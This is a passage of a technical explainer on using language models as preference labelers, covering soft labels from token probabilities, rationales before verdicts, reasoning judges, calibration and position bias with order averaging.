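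Wang and colleagues had models choose between two responses and showed each pair in both orders. Using the mean of the model's judgment distribution instead of the mode raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o gained less than a point. With two answer options, both methods pick the same winner on any single prompt, so the gain must come from combining the two orders. When the two verdicts contradicted each other, the mode produced a tie, while the mean favored the response with stronger support.

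Using token probabilities cannot correct for a labeler that handles the task badly, and it can make the results worse. When Prometheus-2-7B chose between responses without a rationale, it was right on only 33.4% of MT-Bench pairs with the mean and 43.0% with the mode, both worse than guessing.

For soft labels, the size of the preference matters as well as the winner. On MT-Bench pointwise ratings, using the mean reduced squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B.

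The team did not train a reward model or a policy on any of these labels, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to training. Lee and colleagues did train on probabilities, but they did not compare them with labels taken from written verdicts. The labelers in the comparison also date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o gained less from the mean than the smaller models did, and a stronger labeler might gain even less.

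### Ratings from "yes" probabilities and internal activations

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found similar problems with written ratings in a larger group of labelers. They had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent models, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Some smaller models did so 40% to 50% of the time.

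Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs. A ten-point scale reduced such ties to 27%, but the share of pairs that the model ranked opposite to GPT-4's preferences, which the test treated as correct, rose from 7% to 12%.

Girrbach and colleagues then tested three ways to get a score without sampling:

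- **Expected score.** They weighted each score by its token's probability, as in the formula for the mean.
- **Probability of "yes".** They asked whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score.
- **Probes.** They trained a small model to predict quality from the labeler's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes before it produces a token.

The first two methods generally matched or beat written ratings at picking the preferred response, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. The team broke ties between written ratings at random, which makes those ratings look better than they are because random guesses are right half the time. A labeler that ranked 40% of pairs correctly, 10% wrongly and tied on the rest would score 65%.

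The probability of "yes" worked less well as a measure of quality on its own, correlating less with ratings from people and GPT-4 than the expected score did. It was usually close to 0 or 1. A score like this can rank two responses correctly while exaggerating or hiding the difference between them, so it is a doubtful basis for a soft label.

Prometheus failed with both methods because it did not follow the new prompts. Wang and colleagues had got good pointwise results from the same model, possibly because they started its reply for it, so that the next token had to be a score. A labeler trained on one answer format may need its reply started this way when a prompt asks for a different format.

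Probes recovered useful scores from Prometheus, and from Qwen3 14B, whose token probabilities were poorly calibrated. Probes suit a labeler whose activations seem to contain more information about quality than its output does. But a developer needs examples of known quality to train a probe, and hosted models do not normally give access to activations.

### When the interface does not return log-probabilities

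A developer who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Hosted models often provide probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none.

OpenAI's interface has always limited how many tokens it lists at each position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gave a maximum of five, and RubyDoc.info's *Class* page for OpenAI's Ruby library describes a newer limit of 20.

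When one response is clearly better, the losing verdict may be missing from the list of most probable tokens. Its probability is then at most that of the last token listed. If "1" has a probability of 0.97 and the last token has 0.0004, the preference probability for A is at least 0.9996, so the missing value hardly matters. If neither verdict token appears, the developer has no usable label and should check the prompt.

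Reasoning models are a bigger obstacle. They write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden by the interface, before they answer. Support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's reference page for *Create chat completion*. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

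Some models let developers turn reasoning off by setting the effort to "none". OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that accept this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. EvoLink, a vendor, states in its guide to GPT-6 Astra that the model rejects both requests for log-probabilities and the temperature setting.

Even with reasoning turned off, log-probabilities may be unavailable for some output formats. The forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that GPT-5.1, with reasoning effort set to "none", returned them for plain text but gave an empty list when the request specified a structured answer. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases.

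Log-probabilities can be missing from a response without causing an error. One user found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for the top log-probabilities but returned none, because the request lacked a second setting. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, another user reports that GPT-4.1 occasionally left them out despite the request. Labeling software should therefore check every response for them. If it switches to the written verdict without warning when they are missing, the dataset will mix soft and hard labels.

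Other providers have restrictions too. In the 2025 thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum, the user Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected requests for log probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that this interface did not support them yet. Gemini's own interface may not have this restriction.

Access to token probabilities varies by model, so the best check is a short test with the exact model, effort setting and answer format planned for the labeling run.

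Even where log-probabilities are available, a structured answer can hide cases where the labeler would otherwise have written something outside the allowed values. The format restricts the labeler to those values, so the software still receives a valid winner, with no sign that anything went wrong. Running a sample of pairs without the restriction shows how often this happens.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used structured answers from labelers in the GPT-5 family. Where the interface allowed it, they restricted the output to a single field, "winner", with the value "0" or "1". For the example pair, the output would be "0" for response A, which doesn't show whether the choice was close. This was enough for their experiments because they trained policies with the standard DPO loss, which needs only a winner for each pair.

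A developer who wants soft labels from such a labeler can request the same structured answer several times and use the share of verdicts that favor a response as its label. With a reasoning model, each request generates a new chain of reasoning, so 16 verdicts cost about 16 times as much as one. An open-weight labeler can provide the full probabilities in a single call, which avoids this expense, but it may be a weaker judge than the best hosted models.

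## Letting the labeler reason before its verdict

When a labeler writes a rationale before its verdict, the verdict token depends on the rationale as well as the prompt. The rationale can reveal a missing fact or a wrong step, but it also tends to push the preference probability close to 0 or 1.

### The two-step procedure

Lee and colleagues queried the labeler twice for each pair:

1. The first prompt contains the usual preamble, text and responses, but it ends by asking for an explanation of which summary is better, followed by "Rationale:".
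2. The labeler writes a rationale of up to 512 tokens, using greedy decoding.
3. The developer joins the original prompt, the rationale and the usual ending, "Preferred Summary=".
4. The labeler processes the joined text, and the developer reads the preference probability from "1" and "2" as before.

For responses A and B, the end of the second prompt might read:

> Rationale: Summary 1 mentions the deadline and the partner, which are the reasons the man needs advice. Summary 2 is shorter, but it leaves both out and adds a question he did not ask. Summary 1 is better.
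>
> Preferred Summary=

After a text like this, nearly all of the probability falls on "1".

A labeler generates text from left to right, so its reasons can affect its choice only if they come first. One of the rationales that Lee and colleagues print opens with "Summary 2 is better" and then lists reasons, so those reasons came too late. One of them is also false, because Summary 1 does not make the claim it is criticized for. Lee and colleagues use a better order in their prompt for helpful dialogue, where they ask the labeler to discuss each response, then explain which is better, and only then select one.

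These rationales were short, averaging 61 tokens after an 830-token prompt. At the 2023 GPT-4 prices Lee and colleagues used for their estimate, a rationale adds about 15% to the cost of a label if the developer pays for the prompt only once. Models trained to reason at length usually write much longer rationales.

### Why a single rationale sharpens the probability

The labeler could write many different rationales for the same pair, and some would lead to A and others to B. The preference probability that takes all of them into account is an average:

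P(A) = Σ P(z) × P(A | z), summed over all rationales z

P(z) is the probability that the labeler writes rationale z, and P(A | z) is the probability that it chooses A after writing z. The two-step procedure produces one rationale and returns P(A | z) for that rationale alone.

Suppose the possible rationales for the example pair fall into two groups:

| Main point of the rationale | P(z) | P(A given z) | Product |
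|---|---|---|---|
| B leaves out the partner and the deadline | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.679 |
| B is shorter and easier to take in | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.697 |

The average is about 0.70, but a single rationale gives either 0.97 or 0.06, so a label of 0.97 does not show that three rationales in ten would have led to B. In this example, the average nearly equals the 0.698 that the labeler gave without a rationale, but reasoning can also change the average.

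When Bai and colleagues added rationales to Constitutional AI, the model typically named the better option in its rationale, so the probabilities that followed were nearly 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. The team clamped these probabilities before training.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect as the standard deviation of the labeler's answer, with the answer scale running from 0 to 1. For a choice between two responses, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 when p is 0.70 and 0 when the labeler is certain. The averages on RewardBench were:

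| Labeler and task | With a rationale | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing between two responses | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o, rating one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two responses | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |

An average of 0.002 means that GPT-4o was practically certain about almost every pair. At most about one pair in 250 could have had an evenly split verdict, and only if GPT-4o was completely certain about all the others. Soft labels from this setup would be almost identical to hard labels.

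### Recovering the spread with several rationales

A developer can estimate P(A) by sampling several rationales at a temperature of 1, reading the preference probability after each one, and averaging. Five rationales for the example pair might give 0.97, 0.98, 0.05, 0.96 and 0.94, which average 0.78. This label again shows that the choice was not obvious, although it is still 0.08 above 0.70.

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of P(A | z) across rationales, divided by √N. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.42, so the standard error is 0.19 with five rationales and 0.10 with 16.

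Counting 16 written verdicts is only slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.115. Each probability is already close to 0 or 1, so it adds little information to the verdict. Developers whose labeler returns only text therefore lose little at this step.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues labeled every pair in both orders, so 16 rationales per order took 32 generations. They estimated that a label with one rationale per order cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label. With 16 rationales per order, a label would cost about $0.91 if the prompt were charged for every generation, which is more than the human label. Paying for the prompt only once per order would reduce this to about $0.17. The saving is smaller for labelers that write long rationales, because most of their cost comes from the generated text.

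### Conflicting results on accuracy

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had written the comparisons and decided the right answers themselves, and had designed 217 of the comparisons to be harder. Rationales significantly improved accuracy for the larger models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

Rationales made less difference to training. The assistant trained on labels with rationales was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels without them. The two labeling methods also used different models. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote the rationales, while a pretrained model gave the direct verdicts.

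Lee and colleagues found small gains in labeler agreement, and only with some prompts. Each cell gives agreement without a rationale, then with one:

| Preamble and exemplars | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, none | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed, none | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed, one | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
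| Detailed, two | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

The model labeled the same pairs with each prompt, so the uncertainty in each gain depends on how many verdicts changed. If a tenth of the verdicts changed, the standard error of each gain would be about half a point. In that case, the gains with the short preamble are probably real, but the 0.6-point gain on summarization with the detailed preamble could be due to chance.

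A detailed preamble and a rationale may partly serve the same purpose. The preamble gives the labeler the criteria for a good summary. A labeler with only a short instruction has to work them out, which it can do in the rationale.

Wang and colleagues found that rationales often reduced accuracy. When the labelers scored the responses, separately or together, and the team used the mean, the version without a rationale was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Choosing directly between two responses gave different results. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs on which the labeler was right, again using the mean:

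| Labeler | Rating one response: with a rationale | Without | Choosing between two: with a rationale | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

All three small labelers needed a rationale to choose well between two responses, but they rated single responses better without one. On MT-Bench, even GPT-4o chose slightly better with a rationale.

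Each format had only one rationale prompt, which asked for a brief explanation. A better prompt or a longer rationale might have produced different results.

### Possible explanations

Bai and colleagues found that reasoning first helped their larger models, while Wang and colleagues found that it helped their smaller ones, at least for choosing between two responses. Both findings can be true, because a very weak model may write rationales too poor to be useful, and a very strong one may judge most pairs correctly without writing anything down. Labelers between these extremes would then gain the most. Parameter counts from different years are also hard to compare, because an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may be a better judge than a much larger one from 2022.

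Size cannot explain why the same small labelers gained from rationales in one format and lost in the other.

A rationale should help most when the labeler can find an error by working through a response. Results by category on RewardBench partly support this. When Llama-3.1-8B chose between two responses, a rationale raised its accuracy on math and programming from 64.6% to 78.3% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 93.0% to 90.5%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

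When Llama-3.1-8B rated one response at a time, however, writing a rationale first lowered its accuracy on math and programming from 81.9% to 70.2%. A possible reason is that a rationale about one solution mostly ends in a confident rating, which removes the small difference in probabilities that separates it from a similar solution. A rationale about two solutions can point to the step where they differ.

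Rating both responses in one prompt avoids some of this trade-off. Llama-3.1-8B reached 76.8% on RewardBench when it rated the responses without a rationale, better than when it chose between them with a rationale. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing the individual scores already serves as an intermediate reasoning step.

Writing a rationale first concentrates the labeler's probabilities on fewer scores, which removes information that only the mean can use. When the labelers rated single responses on RewardBench, leaving out the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely score. A developer who keeps only the written rating therefore loses much less accuracy by asking for a rationale. When small labelers chose between two responses, the benefit of better reasoning usually outweighed the loss of information from the probabilities.

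Calibration followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o's choices had the lowest squared error without a rationale. For Llama-3.1-8B with two answer options, a rationale reduced the squared error on RewardBench from 0.214 to 0.187, because the labeler was right more often.

### Training a labeler on its own rationales

All of these labelers wrote rationales because they were prompted to. Developers can also train a labeler to write rationales that lead to correct verdicts.

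In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before giving a verdict. The model wrote rationales and verdicts for pairs with known winners, and the team checked which verdicts were right. They then used DPO to train the model to favor rationales that had led to right verdicts over those that had led to wrong ones.

The labeler was first trained on UltraFeedback, a general set of 61,000 pairs. On held-out pairs from the same set, it was right 73.9% of the time, up from 67.75% before training. Fine-tuning it only to imitate the successful rationales gave an accuracy of 67.4%, so the unsuccessful rationales seem to have been important training data.

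The rationales did not help much on familiar data, where a labeler trained to give its verdict directly and a conventional reward model also reached 73% to 74%. They helped more on RewardBench, which was not part of the training. The labeler with rationales scored 81.9% there, and the one without scored 78.9%.

The advantage of using rationales was larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of math, programming and logic problems. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the labeler with rationales reached 87.2% and the one without reached 70.8%, while the conventional reward model did worse than guessing. The comparison somewhat favors rationales, because each verdict from the labeler that used them was a majority vote over 32 rationales.

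In one example of what the training changed, a user asked for the names of two ocean species, and one response named two while the other named three. The untrained labeler wrote about helpfulness, depth and level of detail, and chose the longer answer. The trained labeler wrote that the user had asked for two, and chose the shorter one. Writing a rationale hurt the untrained labeler's judgment here because it gave the labeler more opportunities to praise detail the user hadn't requested.

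Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on rationales from GPT-4, a stronger model, but the fine-tuned model was right on only 62.9% of the UltraFeedback pairs. Two more rounds of training on its own rationales raised this to 71.7%.

### Labelers trained by reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train labelers. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 training pairs without human preference labels. For 5,000 math problems, the worse response was one with a wrong answer. For 17,000 ordinary requests, the worse response was a model's answer to an altered version of the request.

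The labeler wrote a rationale and a verdict for each pair of responses. It received a reward for the right verdict, and a further condition encouraged it to pick the same winner whichever response came first. The algorithm made rationales with above-average rewards more likely. Labelers trained this way learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether each response was correct.

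The team tested the labelers on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. One contains human choices between chatbot responses, and the other contains responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each labeler was right:

| Labeler | Human preferences | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4 | 54.7 |
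| J1-Llama-8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 |

For the 70-billion-parameter labeler, training added 7.2 points on checkable tasks but only 0.4 on human preferences. GPT-4o, which had no such training, matched human preferences slightly better than J1-Llama-70B but scored 15 points lower on checkable tasks. Even DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, agreed with only 68% of the human choices.

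People disagree about which chatbot response is better, so no labeler can match every choice. This may explain why the scores on human preferences are so close. The 8-billion-parameter labeler improved about equally on both parts, perhaps because it began only slightly better than guessing.

*RM-R1* (2025) reports a similar division between tasks. Its labelers first write a rubric for the pair and then judge the responses by it, as *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) explains. The table compares two of them with conventional reward models on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small differences in content without being misled by style:

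| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward, a reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, built on a standard Qwen model | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, built on a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

Starting from a model that had already learned to reason raised the math score by 11.6 points but lowered the chat score by about a point. The advantage over the reward models was also largest in math. Size alone does not explain this advantage, since the 340-billion-parameter reward model did no better in math than the 8-billion-parameter one.

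The reasoning labelers were also better on the benchmark's hard pairs. The Skywork reward model was right on 46.6% of them, worse than guessing, which suggests that something such as style misled it. The stronger of the two RM-R1 labelers was right on 76.7%.

On this evidence, a trained reasoning labeler is a clear improvement for math and code. The expected gain is small for a pair like A and B, where the choice depends partly on how much a reader values brevity. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better on both kinds of pair.

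*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* describes later extensions to images and to agents, which complete tasks over many steps, but notes that work on agents is still early.

### When averaging improves accuracy

Averaging over rationales recovers some of the lost spread, but it does not always produce better verdicts. Lee and colleagues tried it on summarization, with the detailed preamble and no exemplars:

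| Rationales averaged | Temperature | Labeler agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (greedy) | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

The average itself seems to have been worse than the greedy verdict. Too few samples cannot be the cause, because averaging four rationales gave results within 0.4 points of averaging 16.

Lee and colleagues found no common pattern in the rationales, but they suspect that sampling lowered their quality. One rationale, sampled at a temperature of 1, included praise of Summary 2 for mentioning a diagnosis that appears only in Summary 1. The greedy rationale for the same pair was vague but did not contain this mistake.

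Other teams found that averaging or voting helped:

- Bai and colleagues got a small further gain on their 438 comparisons by averaging the probabilities after five rationales.
- Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 rationales. This added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 4.6 points on UltraInteract, and it added 3.8 and 4.9 points on RewardBench for the labelers trained on those two datasets.
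- Whitehouse and colleagues also used 32 rationales, at a temperature of 1. Overall accuracy on PPE rose from 59.8% to 61.3% for J1-Llama-8B and from 69.6% to 70.4% for J1-Llama-70B.

The J1 result is the closest counterexample to Lee and colleagues' finding, because it came from sampling at the same high temperature and comparing the vote with a greedy verdict. The labelers' training may explain the difference. The PaLM 2 labelers had no reinforcement learning, while the J1 labelers were trained on sampled rationales and rewarded for those that ended in the right verdict, which probably made their samples more reliable.

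The test data may have contributed too, because Lee and colleagues' summarization sample contained only clear pairs. A good greedy rationale is often enough to judge a clear pair, and sampling adds chances to make a mistake. Agreement also measures only whether the labeler picks the same winner as the human, so a more realistic preference probability does not by itself improve the scores in the table.

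These explanations are untested, since no experiment has changed the labeler's training while keeping the pairs and temperature the same. A developer can check whether one greedy rationale or four or five sampled ones work better for a particular labeler by comparing them on a few hundred pairs with known winners.

### Calibration of reasoning labelers

Averaging restores the spread only if the labeler's rationales lead to different verdicts. If the labeler reaches the same wrong verdict every time, it will look certain no matter how many rationales the developer samples.

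Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested how well reasoning labelers' confidence matched their accuracy. They compared three measures of confidence:

- **Vote share.** The labeler wrote ten rationales at a temperature of 0.7, and the confidence was the share of verdicts for the more common winner.
- **Stated confidence.** The labeler wrote down a confidence score with its verdict.
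- **A probe.** A linear model, trained on pairs with known winners, predicted from the labeler's activations whether the verdict was right.

They reported the expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped verdicts by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The results on PPE's human preferences were:

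| Labeler | Vote share | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.093 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 0.310 | 0.188 | 0.066 |
| Llama 70B | 0.223 | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.065 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 0.069 | 0.195 | 0.072 |

J1-Llama-8B is right on about 60% of these pairs. If its calibration error of 0.310 comes entirely from overconfidence, its rationales led to the same verdict about 91% of the time, and averaging over them would do very little to reduce that overconfidence.

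The training reward is one reason. Suppose the best available estimate is that A wins with probability 0.7. A labeler that always chooses A earns an expected reward of 0.70, while one that chooses A 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore encourages certainty even on close pairs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the J1 training more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's error but slightly reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's.

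Vote shares worked well for the Qwen labelers, perhaps partly because these labelers gave each response a score, while the Llama labelers named a winner.

The probe was the best or nearly the best measure in every row, and it needed one rationale instead of ten. It was less reliable on RewardBench, where most labelers are right on a large majority of pairs. There, J1-Llama-70B had an error of 0.140 with the probe and 0.031 with vote shares. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe's estimates are cautious, while overconfidence does little harm on easy pairs.

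Stated confidence can be more accurate than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two on 490 pairs. In the group where token probabilities favored A most strongly, they averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. In the corresponding group for stated probabilities, they averaged 0.88 and A won 76% of the time. Across five such groups, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Each group counts equally in these error averages, so a group with few pairs could have a large influence.

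*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* attributes the problem to token probabilities reflecting the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer. Bai and colleagues had found that their pretrained labeler's token probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it gave no rationale, so the problem does not affect every labeler equally.

When a labeler returns only text, a developer has to choose between vote shares and stated probabilities, and neither was consistently better in these tests. On PPE's human preferences, stated probabilities had lower error for both 70-billion-parameter Llama labelers, while vote shares had lower error for both Qwen labelers. A developer can ask for a probability in each sampled answer and check both measures against known winners, which adds almost no computation beyond generating the samples.

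## Showing the pair in both orders

In every prompt so far, response A was Summary 1 and response B was Summary 2. Some of A's preference probability of 0.698 may come from that placement. Many labelers have a position bias, meaning they tend to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Swapping the two responses and asking again shows how much the placement affects the probability.

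### Measuring position bias

Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to three PaLM 2 labelers in both orders. They counted the pairs on which the same position won both times, which means that the winning response changed with the order. The last column gives labeler agreement:

| Labeler | Same position won twice | Position that usually won these pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
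| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

These labelers date from 2023 and were prompted to give a rationale. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models judge the content more faithfully, and that position bias may partly explain why the smaller ones matched human choices less often.

A labeler that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders on half of the pairs, so a high same-position share alone does not prove position bias. But random choices would split those pairs evenly between the first and second positions. PaLM 2 Extra-Small picked the second position in 99% of its same-position pairs, so chance cannot explain its result.

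Some teams report a net measure instead, the distance between the first position's win rate and 50%. For a labeler that always names a winner, it follows from two shares:

net bias = |F − S| / 2

F is the share of pairs on which the first position wins in both orders, and S is the share on which the second position does. For PaLM 2 Large, F is about 17% and S about 1%, which gives a net bias of 8 points. If F and S were both 15%, the net bias would be zero, even though the winner would change on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped.

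### Position bias in newer labelers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the net bias of 21 labelers on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. The bias was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning and frontier models generally had less bias, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4 at 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 at 9.4. If ties are ignored, a labeler with a net bias of 19.2 points must have a same-position share of at least 38%.

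Repeating the prompt in one order would not have revealed the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B returned nearly the same verdicts each time (test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 for both).

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small and mid-sized labelers on texts that people had already rated. One dataset, CLEAR, has school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The other, ASAP 2.0, has student essays with human grades. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the winner changed after a swap. The closest and farthest quarters are the pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in human ratings:

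| Labeler | CLEAR: all pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | ASAP 2.0: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22 | 28 | 10 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 34 | 4 | 27 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21 | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16 | 27 | 3 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 91 | 54 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 43 | 4 | 16 |

For every labeler, swapping the order changed the winner far more often when the two responses were close in quality. This matters for preference labels because responses sampled from the same policy are often close in quality.

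The favored position also depended on the dataset. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had picked whichever text came first in 97% of cases on CLEAR but only 3% on ASAP 2.0. Both Ministral labelers showed the same reversal. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of only 1.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini. MT-Bench mixes different kinds of question, so opposite biases could cancel out.

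Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar contrast between tasks. Its net bias on MT-Bench was 4.1 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that on summaries from the SummEval dataset, the model chose the same position in both orders in 795 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose the second position. A labeler's published bias is therefore a poor guide to its bias on a new task.

Other recent tests use different definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

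- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts every verdict that does not reverse exactly after a swap. The rate on 1,120 pairs was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.
- *LLMAdBench* also allows ties and counts an error when a tie becomes a win. Its eight labelers had an average error of 31.4%, and the best of them had 24.4%.
- *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts the pairs on which the same position wins twice. The rate was 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on WP-Bench, one of its datasets.

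### Averaging the two orders

Order averaging takes three steps:

1. Put A first and read the preference probability for A from "1".
2. Swap the responses, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and read the preference probability for A from "2".
3. Average the two probabilities.

In the example, the first prompt gave A 0.698. Suppose that after the swap, the labeler's log-probabilities are −0.60 for "1" and −0.80 for "2". A is now Summary 2, so its preference probability is:

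P(A better) = sigmoid(−0.80 − (−0.60)) = sigmoid(−0.20) = 0.450

The average is (0.698 + 0.450) / 2 = 0.574. A still wins, but by much less than the first prompt suggested.

Greedy decoding would have returned "1" both times, which means A in the first prompt and B in the second. These verdicts contradict each other, so they don't show which response is ahead. The probabilities suggest that A is, because 0.698 is farther above 0.5 than 0.450 is below it.

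The most likely programming mistake is to average the probability of "1" across both prompts. That gives (0.698 + 0.550) / 2 = 0.624, which measures the labeler's preference for the first position and depends hardly at all on the responses. If nearly all the labels in a dataset fall on the same side of 0.5, this mistake is a likely cause.

A labeler that reasons before choosing needs to write a new rationale for each order, because a rationale that ends with "Summary 1 is better" would point to the wrong summary after the swap.

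Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders for all their labels. Even PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which favored the same position in both orders on more than half of the pairs, produced usable labels this way. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on those labels to the supervised baseline 68% of the time, or an estimated 59% if the summaries had been equally long.

### Separating the responses from their positions

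A simple model explains why some verdicts change after a swap and others do not. It uses log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)), which here equal the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdict tokens. The model assumes that A's log-odds are the sum of two parts:

- A first: d + b
- A second: d − b

Here d is the labeler's preference for A over B, and b is its preference for the first position. In the example, d + b = 0.84 and d − b = −0.20. Half the sum gives d = 0.32, and half the difference gives b = 0.52.

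Swapping the order changes the winner whenever b is larger than d in absolute value. In this example, the labeler's preference for the first position outweighs its preference for A, so the hard verdicts conflict. Close pairs have a small d, so even a mild position bias can reverse their verdicts, which fits the pattern that Brocai and Becker found.

Averaging the log-odds removes b completely and leaves d. The resulting preference probability is sigmoid(0.32) = 0.579, almost the same as the 0.574 from averaging probabilities. The two methods diverge when the position bias is large, especially if one response is also clearly better:

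| d | b | A first | A second | Average of probabilities | From averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.698 | 0.450 | 0.574 | 0.579 |
| 0.32 | 3 | 0.965 | 0.064 | 0.515 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.926 | 0.815 | 0.870 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.881 |

When there are two answer options, both methods always pick the same winner. They differ only in how strong the preference looks. The average of the probabilities is closer to 0.5 than the other method's result unless b or d is zero.

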